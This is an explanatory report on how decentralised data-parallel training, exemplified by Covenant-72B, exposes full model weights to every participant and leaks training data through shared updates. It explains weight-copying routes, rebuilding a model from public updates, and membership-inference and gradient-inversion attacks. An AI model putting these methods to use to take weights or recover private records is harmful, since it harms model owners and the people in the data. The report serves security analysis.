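# Model confidentiality and data privacy when every node in a distributed training run holds the full weights

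## What does each node hold in a data-parallel training run?

Data-parallel training trains one neural network on many machines at once. Each machine holds a complete copy of the model and works on a different part of the training data, and the machines regularly exchange corrections to keep their copies the same. AI companies have long done this inside their own data centres, where they keep sole control of the model however many machines hold it. Since about 2024, start-ups have also been doing it over the ordinary internet on machines that belong to other people. This is a problem for confidentiality because the owner of each machine then has a complete copy of the model.

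In this report, a *participant* is a person or organisation that contributes computing power or data to a training run. A *node* is one machine, or one tightly connected group of machines, that takes part as a unit. One participant may run several nodes.

### Weights, gradients and optimiser state

A language model consists of an architecture, which is a fairly short description of a calculation, and *weights* (or parameters), the numbers used in that calculation. The weights start out random, and the training program adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts the next word of a text well. Anyone who has both the architecture and the weights can run the model without anything more from the people who trained it.

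The running example is Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights that the start-up Covenant AI trained with outside contributors and announced in March 2026. At two bytes per weight, a common format, the weights take up 144 gigabytes, which fits on a large USB stick.

A node in training stores the weights plus several other numbers for each weight. For each batch of text, it runs the model and measures the *loss*, a number that is high when the predictions are bad. It then computes the *gradient*, a list with one number per weight showing how fast the loss would change if that weight moved a little. An *optimiser* converts gradients into changes to the weights. AdamW, the optimiser in Covenant-72B, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of past gradients and one of their squares, which make up its *optimiser state*. Running the model afterwards requires only the weights.

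A node needs the whole model to compute a gradient for it in the ordinary way. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), a paper on how to train without complete copies, describes an early volunteer run in which each node computes gradients for the full model and "hence has a copy of model weights". Such a complete working copy is called a *replica*.

### One round of training

In plain data parallelism, the nodes average their gradients after every batch. The cables inside a data centre can carry that traffic, but home connections are too slow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that for a model with 671 billion parameters, on nodes that upload at 60 megabits per second, each exchange would take about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

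DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, is a method from Google DeepMind researchers (2023) that makes the exchanges rare. One round goes like this:

1. Every node starts from the same weights and sets a copy of them aside.
2. Each node trains alone for a number of steps on its own data. In Covenant-72B the number was 30. The replicas drift apart.
3. Each node subtracts its new weights from the copy it set aside. The difference is its *pseudo-gradient*, which stands in for the gradients of all the steps in between.
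4. The nodes exchange pseudo-gradients and average them.
5. Each node applies the average to the copy from step 1. Since everyone started from the same numbers and applied the same correction, everyone arrives at the same new model.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, write the rule as follows, leaving aside compression for the moment:

$$\Delta_r^{(t)} = \theta^{(t)} - \theta_r^{(t,H)}$$

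$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \alpha \, \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \Delta_r^{(t)}$$

Here θ(t) is the shared weights at the start of round t, θ_r is the weights of node r after its H local steps, and R is the number of nodes. The outer learning rate α sets how far the shared model moves.

If a single weight starts the round at 0.50 and two nodes finish their local steps with 0.44 and 0.48, their pseudo-gradients are 0.06 and 0.02, which average 0.04. With α = 1, the new shared value is 0.46, the same as averaging the two nodes' weights. With α = 0.65, it is 0.474. Covenant-72B ran with α = 1 until late in training, when progress stalled and the team lowered it to 0.65. DiLoCo's rule also carries over some momentum from earlier rounds, which gives much better models than plain averaging, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026).

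With 500 local steps per round, the nodes communicate 500 times less often than if they synchronized after every step, but model quality suffers. Epoch AI estimates that going from one node to eight lowers quality by as much as a 1.5-fold cut in computing power would.

SparseLoCo, the method behind Covenant-72B, also shrinks each message. It cuts the pseudo-gradient into chunks of 4,096 numbers, keeps the 64 largest in absolute value from each chunk, and rounds those to 2 bits each. Each number kept also needs 12 bits to record its position in the chunk. A chunk therefore takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits, compared with 131,072 at 32 bits per number, which gives the 146-fold compression that Lidin and colleagues report. The node keeps the remainder in a local buffer, shrinks it slightly, and adds it to the next round's pseudo-gradient, so that small but persistent corrections are eventually sent.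 With 20 nodes, a round consisted of 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication.

None of this reduces the number of weights each node holds. By the same arithmetic, a compressed update for Covenant-72B is about 2 gigabytes instead of 288, but the node that receives it still applies it to all 72 billion weights. If anything, smaller updates make confidentiality harder to maintain, because people without data-centre cabling can join the run, and each of them needs a full copy of the model.

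### Who held Covenant-72B

Anyone with the hardware could join without approval. A node needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are data-centre chips, and Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, puts the cost at about $50 an hour. The nodes coordinated through Bittensor, a blockchain that pays contributors in its own token. Each node posted its compressed pseudo-gradient to online storage whose location everyone on the network could see. A validator then scored the submissions, mainly by checking on small samples of text whether each update lowered the loss, and selected up to 20 per round. Every node downloaded and applied the selected updates.

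On average, 24.4 nodes were active in a round and 16.9 contributed to it. In a typical round, therefore, about seven nodes did work that the validator did not use, and each needed an up-to-date replica to do it. Lidin and colleagues count at least 70 different contributing nodes over the whole run, so the set of machines that held the model at some point was larger still.

Cruz, whose company Macrocosmos builds a rival system, points out that a single node in a data-parallel run could in principle train the model by itself, only more slowly. A participant who leaves with a replica can therefore keep training it as well as use it.

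Covenant AI published the model's weights, so this run had no need to keep them secret. The model was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, only slightly above the 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, estimates that the run used around 160 chips, while leading models take tens or hundreds of thousands. Confidentiality becomes a serious problem only if runs like this one produce models that someone wants to sell or restrict. Epoch AI found that the computing power behind decentralised projects has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against 5-fold for frontier training, but from a base roughly a thousand times smaller, and it doubts that they will catch up this decade.

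In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on at most 14 nodes. Only approved contributors could join, and each held the full model. The run used DiLoCo with 100 local steps, so the nodes computed for about 38 minutes and then synchronised for more than eight minutes.

Covenant-72B still appears to be the largest finished data-parallel run over the internet as of December 2026, although other projects cite higher parameter counts. 0G, a blockchain company, compares the 107 billion parameters of its DiLoCoX with Covenant's 72 billion, but its own comparison lists DiLoCoX as a training framework and Covenant-72B as a model. Cruz's Orion-100B has 100 billion parameters, but the run split them among the nodes, and Macrocosmos stopped it for cost reasons after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what Covenant-72B was trained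 on. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported that Covenant's old network, by then without the Covenant team, promised a trillion-parameter run for May 2026. That summer the network produced a 10-billion-parameter model, which came out of a 70-day contest, according to dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. Independent contributors kept training challengers from the current best version, so they too started with a full copy of the weights.

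### Sharding inside a node

In descriptions of Covenant-72B, each node "shards" the model across its GPUs. This technique, *fully sharded data parallelism* (FSDP), is meant to save memory and is not a confidentiality safeguard. The weights, gradients and optimiser state of a 72-billion-parameter model don't fit on one GPU, so each of the node's eight GPUs stores an eighth of them. To compute a layer, the GPUs send one another their parts of it, use the assembled layer, and then discard the parts they received.

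One participant owns all eight GPUs and controls the computer they sit in, so it can save a checkpoint, a routine training operation that writes all the shards to disk. Even a single GPU handles every layer in full during each step. Sharding could keep the model from a participant only if other participants held some of the shards. Pipeline parallelism works that way, since each node has only a block of consecutive layers. Pluralis Research's *Agora* (2026) claims that no party ever has the full weights in its pipeline-parallel run.

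### Nodes that only generate text

Some nodes in a training run don't compute gradients. In *reinforcement learning*, which usually comes after the main training, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and an update makes the better ones more likely. Producing the attempts is most of the work and is easy to hand out to strangers. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 nodes in this way to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. According to Epoch AI, the nodes that generated text used four times as much computing power as those that did the training.

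A generating node sends back nothing but text, so one might hope it could do with less of the model. But generating text simply is running the model, and each new token requires a pass through all the layers. A node that generates on its own needs every weight. It can do without gradients and optimiser state, which means that a smaller machine will do, and so more people can afford to hold a replica. The replica may be slightly stale, since systems of this type commonly let nodes generate with a version two to five updates old. Anyone who wanted to keep the model would hardly mind. (Several machines can also divide a model between them for generation. Prime Intellect did so in another project, SYNTHETIC-2, and then the argument about the lone node no longer applies.)

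### One owner or many

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) write that policy discussions often confuse two arrangements, which can both use the same algorithm. They define *distributed training* as training at several distant sites under one coordinating organisation, and their example is OpenAI's GPT-4.5. *Decentralised training* draws on computing power from a community, with no central coordinator, and their example is INTELLECT-1. They concede that no training system is yet fully decentralised, and a company decided who could join INTELLECT-1. The important difference for the model's secrecy is that the machines have one owner in distributed training and many in decentralised training.

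*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes how Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Each unit, which Google calls a learner, has a full replica of the model, as in Covenant-72B. Because Google alone controls all the learners, an outsider who wants the weights has to break in or bribe someone, whereas a participant in a decentralised run gets them as part of the job.

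### Two things to protect

Participants might want two protections from one another: *weight confidentiality*, which means that no participant can obtain a usable copy of the model, and *data privacy*, which means that participants cannot learn about one another's training data. People often call both "privacy", but systems that provide one frequently do nothing to provide the other.

Covenant-72B sought neither weight confidentiality nor data privacy. Its organisers prepared and distributed the training text, which was mostly public web pages, and the finished weights were published online. Agora aims only for weight confidentiality because it also trained on a public collection of web text and so had no private documents to protect. Hospitals that train a model together on their patients' records may be content for every hospital to keep the result, but none can let the others find out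 who its patients are. Rival companies that pool their customer data to build a product might need both properties.

Kryś and colleagues count access to private data among the main attractions of decentralised training, since owners of conversations or vehicle data could contribute without handing over the files. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026), a survey of training on scattered devices, goes further, calling methods that avoid data sharing "intrinsically *privacy-preserving*". That is true of the files, which stay where they are, but each node also sends out pseudo-gradients computed from them.

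## Why can a participant not be stopped from keeping the model?

Covenant AI gave its model away, so nobody had a reason to steal it. If the company had wanted to sell access instead, but still trained with a replica on every node, it would have had to stop every participant, and anyone able to break into a participant's machine, from keeping the weights. It could not have done this because a node has to read every weight to do its work.

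### Possible attackers

Research on joint training usually starts with an *honest-but-curious* participant, who runs the software as instructed but studies everything that passes through the machine. A *malicious* participant also breaks the rules, for instance by altering the software or sending false updates. Several participants may *collude* by pooling what they have seen. An outsider may also break into one node.

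These distinctions matter a lot for data privacy but hardly at all for the weights. Honest-but-curious participants are normally the weakest adversaries a protocol has to withstand, but here they get the complete model in memory just by following the rules, and need only save it. A malicious participant can damage the training but can't get any more of the model. Colluders gain nothing because each already has the full model. An outsider can target whichever node has the worst security.

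Cryptographic protocols for joint training don't usually try to stop participants from keeping the model. *FastSecAgg* (2020), a protocol for adding up participants' updates without revealing any single one, guarantees that colluders learn nothing about the others' updates "besides what can be inferred from the output of the summation". In data-parallel training, that output gives every node the next version of the model, so every participant can keep the weights even when the guarantee holds in full.

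### Encryption on disk and in transit

Disk encryption protects against someone who steals the disk, and connection encryption protects against someone who taps the line. In both cases the node itself has the key, because it needs readable numbers to compute with. A neural network layer multiplies its inputs by weights, so if an input is 2 and the weight is 0.46, the layer needs 0.92. Ordinary encryption replaces 0.46 with bits that have no arithmetic relation to it, so doubling them gives a meaningless result. The node therefore has to decrypt the weights into memory, on a machine whose owner has administrator rights.

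Even the strictest security plans work within this limit. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) note that sensitive data must be unencrypted during computation, so their *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for defending models against the most capable states, calls for chips that resist physical tampering.

A report on securing model weights by the research organisation RAND (2024) points out that most uses of a model don't require free access to all the weights. A company can therefore have its staff work through an interface that makes copying hard, much as a chatbot's customers get answers without getting the model. A decentralised run lacks this option because each node rewrites the weights at every training step, on hardware in the participant's own building.

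The two known ways around the problem are to compute on numbers that stay encrypted and to use processors that prevent their owner from reading the data inside. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) describes both and says that general-purpose cryptographic methods are often too slow for practical use.

### What a copy costs

Sending Covenant-72B's 144 gigabytes over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes about 3.2 hours. A participant who only wants to keep the model can save it to an external drive in minutes.

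Training it was far more expensive. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token, which gives

$$6 \times (72 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.1 \times 10^{12}) \approx 4.8 \times 10^{23}$$

operations. The settings that Lidin and colleagues report allow a more tangible estimate. At each of the 30 local steps, a node processed 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so it got through about 11.8 million tokens per round. The whole run therefore needed about 93,000 node-rounds (one node working for one round), which would have taken a single node almost four years. At the $50 an hour that Cruz gives for such a node, the bill comes to about $1.6 million.

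The more participants there are, the more likely it is that at least one of them leaks the model. If each of *n* participants leaks it with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If each participant independently has a 2% chance of leaking the model, the chance that at least one does is 33% with 20 participants and 76% with 70, the number of contributing nodes that Lidin and colleagues counted. To keep the risk below 5% with 70 participants, each one's chance of leaking could be no more than about 1 in 1,400.

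The 2% is an illustration, and nobody has measured the real figure. Independence between participants is also doubtful, because a flaw in the shared training software could expose many nodes at once, and a buyer offering a high price would tempt every participant. The number 70 is uncertain too. Lidin and colleagues treat it as a minimum because identities on the blockchain can change hands, but one person could also hold several.

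### The excludability ratio

*Unextractable Protocol Models* offers a measure of how well a run protects its model. Economists call a good *excludable* if its producers can deny it to people who don't pay. The *excludability ratio* applies the idea to models:

$$\mathcal{E}_r = \frac{C(M')}{C(\hat{M})}$$

C(M̂) is the computing needed to train the original model, and C(M′) is the computing needed to obtain an equivalent one by the best available attack, including any the attacker did as a participant. "Equivalent" means performing within a set tolerance of the original. A ratio of 1 means the attack takes as much computing as training from scratch, and a ratio of 0 means it takes none.

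Under full replication, the ratio is close to 0. An attacker could rent one node near the end of a run like Covenant-72B, download the current weights, and do a single round of work, which is one node-round out of 93,000, or a ratio of about 0.00001. Even a participant who stayed for the whole run and did an average share of the work would have supplied only about 6% of the computing and been paid for it.

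*Unextractable Protocol Models* treats a ratio above 0.1 as very likely out of reach for individual attackers and small coalitions. That may hold for a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. For Covenant-72B, a tenth of the training cost is about $160,000, which many small companies could pay, so the ratio alone doesn't show whether an attacker could afford it.

Keeping the weights secret also protects a model less as time passes. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace continues, a rival who never sees the weights could match the model after about eight months with half the original computing.

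Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence*, ruled out replicated training because every node has the full weights, and hence "a single bad actor would extract the model". His standard was that obtaining the weights should take at least as much computing as training them did, a ratio of at least 1. Long's company, Pluralis, develops a competing way of training, so it has an interest in the claim, but the arithmetic supports it.

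### Keeping a copy up to date

A participant who copies the weights halfway through a run and then leaves has a half-trained model. Further training is one way to finish it. A much cheaper way is to read the updates that the other nodes go on exchanging. In each round, every node subtracts the same average correction from the same weights, so a copy made at round *t* becomes the model of round *T* by subtraction alone:

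$$\theta^{(T)} = \theta^{(t)} - \sum_{s=t}^{T-1} \alpha_s \, \bar{\Delta}^{(s)}$$

where Δ̄(s) is the average pseudo-gradient of round *s* and α_s is that round's outer learning rate. If a weight was 0.46 when the participant left, and the next two corrections were 0.03 and −0.01 (with α = 1), it is now 0.44. This requires no training data and no expensive chips, only the updates and the published rule for combining them.

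In Covenant-72B the updates were easy to get. Learn Bittensor, a guide to the network, explains that contributors make their updates public by sharing the read keys to their online storage. They do this so that others can check the work.

At about 2 gigabytes each, the compressed updates of twenty contributors come to about 39 gigabytes per round, so keeping up with rounds of 21 minutes takes a connection of around 250 megabits per second. (These sizes follow from the compression settings. They are hard to square with the 70 seconds of communication that Lidin and colleagues report at a limit of 500 megabits per second, which leaves time for only 4.4 gigabytes of downloads. Either the files were smaller or much of the transfer happened while the nodes were computing.)

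After four rounds, the updates add up to more data than a fresh copy of the model, so using them to keep an old copy current makes sense mainly for someone who has lost access to the weights but can still read the storage, such as a participant expelled for cheating. An organiser could encrypt the updates and change the key whenever someone leaves, but any remaining participant could pass the updates on. *Secure aggregation*, which reveals only the sum of the updates, doesn't help either, because the sum is enough to bring the old copy up to date.

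Even someone who never joined the run may be able to rebuild the final model. Training starts from random weights, and if open code generates them from a published seed, anyone can reproduce them. A person who saved every public update from the first round on could then apply those updates to get the final weights.

### Whitelists, contracts and late joining

An organiser can admit only participants it has approved. Prime Intellect did this for INTELLECT-1, and Lidin and colleagues name Psyche Consilience, with 40 billion parameters, as another run with a whitelist. A whitelist reduces the number of replicas and probably the chance that any one of them leaks. With 14 participants, the peak number of nodes in INTELLECT-1, and the same 2% chance of a leak from each, the chance of at least one leak falls to 25%. But an approved participant still gets a full copy of the model, on machines that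 may be no harder to break into than a stranger's.

Giving a model only to approved recipients has failed to prevent leaks before. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Meta had given its model only to researchers who applied for access. Mistral's chief executive blamed its leak on an employee of an early customer.

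A whitelist is also only as reliable as the identity check behind it. In Agora, Pluralis's own training run, contributors sign in with a token from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Pluralis's *Startup sequence* says the company uses the token "for identity only". Accounts there are free, so the token identifies an account but not necessarily a known person. This could allow a *Sybil attack*, in which one party poses as many participants or keeps returning under new names. Participants in a data-parallel run don't need false names to get the whole model, but false names make it hard to keep an expelled participant out.

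Contracts can forbid copying and set damages. They suit a small group of hospitals or companies that know one another and have reputations and assets to lose. Their main weakness is that a participant can copy the model without leaving any trace that others can see. If the model turns up in public, the organiser has to prove whose copy it was, perhaps in a foreign court, and the damages may far exceed what the culprit can pay. The contract also doesn't bind third parties who download the leaked model. In a network of strangers there may be nobody to sue, so it makes sense that Long wanted ownership of a model to be a technical property that "does not rely on contracts or external enforcement".

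Organisers can also control when people join. Pluralis's *Fault tolerance* describes a trial phase in which newcomers receive the averaged parameters from the start while "contributing nothing". Pluralis divides its model, so those parameters are only one part of it. In a data-parallel run, the same procedure would give newcomers the entire model before they had done any useful work, and the later they joined, the better the model they would get. An organiser could first test newcomers on an old or smaller model, but would eventually have to give them the current weights. Closing admission early would keep latecomers out, but the run would then shrink whenever someone left. Covenant-72B relied on new participants to replace those who dropped out.

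An organizer could also keep the last stage of training in-house. After the distributed run, Covenant AI itself trained its model on another 14.8 billion tokens of conversations and worked problems to turn it into a chatbot. If it had kept the result secret, participants would have had only the unfinished version. But repeating that stage takes only about 1.3% as much computing as the main run, so the excludability ratio is roughly 0.013. The ratio would be higher for a model with much longer final training. It also leaves out the cost of obtaining suitable data, although Covenant AI drew partly on open collections.

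### One owner with many sites

A company that trains across several of its own data centres doesn't have to share the model with outsiders, but every site holds a full replica, so a thief needs to steal only one to get the whole model.

RAND's report is the usual reference for how much protection a model's owner needs. RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts to identify 38 ways of stealing weights and define five security levels, each based on the attackers it should withstand.

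| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of protection for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Storage only on servers, encrypted transfers, monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Central storage, interfaces that resist copying |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Protected processors, hardware limits on outgoing data |
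| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network |

In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading labs were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and acknowledged that no lab says so publicly. RAND considered SL5 impossible in 2024.

A decentralised run with full replicas can't get far up this scale. At SL2, RAND considers it critical to gather all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems, and at SL3 the attackers include insiders. Every participant in such a run is an insider who controls any monitoring on their own machine. Some of RAND's experts insisted that no more than a few tens of people should have access to the weights, though others thought such a limit unnecessary. Covenant-72B's 70 contributing nodes would strain that limit even without counting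 the staff behind them.

A single owner can do much better by vetting employees and applying uniform rules, but it has to do so at every site. RAND warns that a thief can take the weights from a less secure copy even if security is otherwise comprehensive. If Google had protected three of the four regions in its Decoupled DiLoCo run to SL4 and the fourth to SL2, the model would have had SL2 protection. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the great advantage weights have over research ideas is that they can be kept in one place, while ideas spread through conversations and documents. Training across several sites gives up part of that advantage.

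The draft standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 shows how serious the conflict becomes at SL5. It requires the machines that handle the weights to sit in a *weight enclave*, an isolated network within a single facility. A company may have several enclaves, but no network may connect them directly. Hardware also limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so that getting the model out would take too long even for an undetected thief. The draft explicitly assumes that the model is much larger than the data that has to leave for legitimate reasons, because otherwise the limit would not work.

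Distributed training breaks that assumption. Even with SparseLoCo's compression, 73 updates contain as much data as the model itself. A connection just fast enough to send one update per 21-minute round could send out a copy of the whole model in about 26 hours. If the company slowed the connection until theft took a year, each update would take five days to send. These proportions don't depend on the model's size, because the weights and the updates grow in proportion.

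Thiergart and colleagues concede that training across distant sites "may prove infeasible" under their rules, and ask for evidence on whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against a hostile state. Better hardware could relax the rules, but much of it is not yet available. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what AI security most needed. Protected processors for sensitive components ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights ranked eighth. For now, the draft standard allows large transfers between enclaves only on encrypted physical media. Its one example of distributed training under that rule, which Thiergart and colleagues call speculative, is reinforcement learning in which the sites physically transport their gradients to each other once a day.

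## What can participants learn about one another's training data?

In a data-parallel run, participants keep their training files to themselves but share numbers computed from them, and those numbers can reveal the data in three ways. Every participant receives the shared model, which may have memorised some of its training data. Depending on the system, a central server or the other participants may also see each participant's individual update. And anyone who keeps two successive versions of the model can compare them to see how it changed.

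Most research on these leaks concerns *federated learning*, in which organisations or phones train a model on private data and send updates to a central server, which averages them and returns the result. DiLoCo works in much the same way, so the findings largely carry over, although the experiments usually involve far smaller models.

### Working out an update by subtraction

Suppose two hospitals train a model together and see only the average of their pseudo-gradients. If the first hospital's value for one weight is 0.06 and the average is 0.04, that hospital can double the average and subtract its own value to get the other hospital's value, 0.02. Either hospital can do this for every weight and so compute the other's update exactly.

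With *N* participants, the first one gets the sum of all the others:

$$N\bar{\Delta} - \Delta_1 = \sum_{r=2}^{N} \Delta_r$$

The more participants there are, the less the sum of their updates reveals about any one of them. But if all the participants except one pool their own updates, they can subtract these from the sum to get the remaining participant's update. A participant that doesn't receive the average update can calculate it from two successive versions of the model and the published update rule.

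In Covenant-72B nobody had to subtract anything, because every node downloaded the selected updates themselves and could study each one separately.

### Was this record in the training data?

*Membership inference* is an attack that determines whether a particular record was part of the training data. The attacker must already have the record, but learning that it was in the data can still expose private information. For example, if a group of cancer clinics trained the model, it reveals that the person was a patient at one of them.

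Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, tested whether an insider can tell if a record was in the training data. Their attack works because training pushes the gradient of the loss on each training record towards zero. An attacker who has the weights can compute the gradient for any record and check whether it looks like that of a training record. Nasr and colleagues trained a second neural network to do this, using records that the attacker already knew were in or out of the training data.

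In one experiment, a participant who saw only the averaged model, an image classifier, tried to tell which images had been used to train it. Half of the images had been, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attack was right 89.0% of the time with two participants, 78.1% with three, 76.7% with four and 67.2% with five. On another classifier with four participants, an attack from the central server, which sees individual updates, was right 79.2% of the time, compared with 72.2% for a participant.

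A malicious participant can improve on this by sending an update that makes the model worse on the record in question. If another participant has that record, their next round of training sharply corrects the damage. Sending such updates raised the malicious participant's accuracy from 72.2% to 76.7%.

Nasr and colleagues also tested what an attacker can learn by comparing two versions of a model. They trained models on 60% of the data, continued training on the remaining 40%, and gave the attacker both versions. The attacker could distinguish the newly added records from records never used in training with 67% to 72% accuracy, and from the older training records with 58% to 64% accuracy. If a hospital had joined between the two versions, recognizing a record as newly added would suggest that it described one of that hospital's patients.

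These figures probably overstate the danger for large language models. The attacker knew thousands of training images in advance, and the classifiers were trained on the same images up to 300 times. The server's accuracy was 57.4% when it observed only rounds from the first 25 passes over the data, and 85.1% when it observed rounds spread between the 100th and 300th passes. Large language models are usually trained on most of their text only once or a few times. A small model that hospitals train repeatedly on the same records is much closer to what Nasr and colleagues tested.

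### Rebuilding the data from a gradient

*Gradient inversion* reconstructs the training data itself. Zhu and colleagues introduced the attack in 2019. The attacker starts with random data, computes its gradient, and keeps adjusting the data until the gradient matches the one a participant sent. This works well for images because pixel values can be changed in small steps, whereas words can't. *FedSpy-LLM* (2026) credits Zhu's method with the first reconstruction of text from gradients, but notes that the method worked less well with longer texts and larger batches.

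*DAGER* (2024) introduced an attack that recovers text exactly, using the algebra of a single layer. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, a vector, whose length is the model's *width*. If *X* contains the vectors entering a layer, *W* is the layer's weights and *Y* = *XW* is its output, the gradient for the weights is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = X^{\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial Y}$$

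If a layer with two outputs processes one token with the vector (2, 3), and the gradients of the loss with respect to those outputs are 0.1 and −0.2, the columns of the weight gradient are (0.2, 0.3) and (−0.4, −0.6). Both are multiples of (2, 3), so they reveal the direction of the token's vector. With several tokens, each column is a weighted sum of their vectors.

The attacker has the model, and therefore the vector of every token in its vocabulary, so it can check which of these vectors could be part of the mixtures. A wrong token almost never passes this check as long as the batch has fewer tokens than the model's width. The attacker then puts the tokens in order by extending each sentence one token at a time and running the same check on the second layer.

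On GPT-2, a small model with a width of 768, the attack recovered 98.0% of the words in batches of 32 film-review sentences, but only 2.8% in batches of 64 and none in batches of 128. On Llama 2 7B, with a width of 4,096, it recovered 99.7% in batches of 128. Larger models can therefore leak more, because they are usually wider. An earlier attack, LAMP, recovered less than 10% of the words on GPT-2 in batches of eight.

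Exact matching fails when someone adds noise to the gradient. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov et al., 2026) replaces the pass-or-fail check with a gradual search that moves each guessed vector closer to the space of possible mixtures. In tests on Google's Gemma 3 4B, random noise reduced the older attack's results to almost nothing, while TIGER still scored above 70% on word overlap at noise levels up to 0.001. The tests favoured the attacker, who knew the number and length of the texts and picked starting guesses using word statistics from the same collection of Wikipedia articles. Even so, defences that stop current attacks may fail against later ones.

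Other recent work has also moved towards realistic training conditions. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) argued that researchers had underestimated the threat to language models. *SOMP* (2026) reported its largest gains over earlier attacks on long texts and larger batches, where those attacks had done worst.

### Do local steps and compression help?

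A pseudo-gradient from Covenant-72B is much harder to invert than the gradients in these experiments, mainly because it covers so much more text. The model's width is 8,192, and a node processed 393,216 tokens at each local step, or 48 times the width. Over 30 steps, the total was 1,440 times the width. With that many tokens, every token in the vocabulary would pass the exact check.

The number of local steps matters less than the amount of distinct text. In one *DAGER* test, a participant trained GPT-2 for ten passes over 16 sentences, four at a time, and shared only the total weight change after all 40 steps. The attack still recovered 95.4% of the words, and 96.0% when the participant made 20 passes. These tests used simple gradient steps, whereas AdamW rescales each weight's step separately, which would probably disturb the pattern the attack relies on.

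So a large training run on a broad collection of text has some natural protection that a small run may lack. If a hospital shared a gradient after every batch of eight 400-token patient notes, each batch would contain 3,200 tokens, fewer than the width of Llama 2 7B. A long run also gives an attacker many updates from the same participant. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists leakage that builds up over several rounds among the newer attacks.

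Compression can leave training data recoverable. Biswas, Even and colleagues (2024), in *Noiseless Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Learning*, had 100 nodes train a small image classifier, each on a batch of 16 pictures, and then tried to rebuild the pictures. They scored the results by how different they looked from the originals, so a higher score means more privacy. Sharing everything scored 0.266, and sharing only the largest eighth of the numbers scored 0.346, with many pictures still recognisable. Sharing a random eighth scored 0.781 and gave only blurs. The training data influences the largest numbers most, and those are the numbers SparseLoCo sends. Covenant-72B sent only one number in 64, rounded to 2 bits, which is far heavier compression than anything in that test.

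Fine-tuning with a small *adapter*, an add-on that leaves the original weights unchanged, also reduces how much participants send. *DAGER* already reports recovering about 94% to 95% of the text from one common type of adapter, though *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026) calls the risks of this setup underexplored.

Covenant-72B's check on its participants suggests that some trace of the training data survives even heavy compression. Lidin and colleagues describe a validator that tested whether a participant's update improved the model more on the text assigned to that participant than on other text. This amounts to membership inference on a whole portion of the dataset, and it could work only if the updates carried some trace of their data. The paper doesn't report how reliable the test was, and recognising a large body of text is much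 easier than recovering a single document.

### Removing the central server

*On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* (Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso, 2022) concluded that peer-to-peer training is worse for privacy than ordinary federated learning. In ordinary federated learning only the server sees individual updates, while in a peer-to-peer network every participant sees those of its neighbours. Many advocates of peer-to-peer training claim that it improves privacy because no central server sees everyone's updates.

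Unlike in Covenant-72B, each node in the networks they studied averages its model only with a few neighbours, so the nodes' models differ for much of the run. This creates an additional leak, because a node's model reflects its own data more than anyone else's. More connections reduce this leak but let each participant see more individual updates.

To invert a neighbour's gradient, an attacker has to know the weights the neighbour started from. An attacker connected to all of the neighbour's contacts can work these out by averaging the models those contacts sent in the previous round. The attacker then gets the gradient from the difference between these weights and the neighbour's updated model. Pasquini and colleagues rebuilt recognisable pictures from a batch of 16 in this way. In a run like Covenant-72B, the attacker doesn't have to work out the starting weights, because all the nodes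 start each round from the same ones.

A malicious peer can choose its victim's weights. Suppose the victim averages three values for a certain weight: its own 0.44, an honest neighbour's 0.48 and the attacker's. If the attacker wants the result to be 0.90, it sends 1.78, since (0.44 + 0.48 + 1.78) / 3 = 0.90. It can then choose weights that make the victim's next gradient reveal as much as possible. Covenant-72B limited such attacks by scaling each update relative to the median size, so that no single contribution could dominate.

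In their 2024 survey, *Decentralized Federated Learning*, Hallaji, Razavi-Far and colleagues likewise say that removing the server ends the threats it posed but creates new ones. The experiments by Pasquini and colleagues show that peers can gain the same access as a server, and dozens of strangers are harder to supervise than a server. Those experiments mostly used small image classifiers, so they don't show how much a peer could recover from a large language model.

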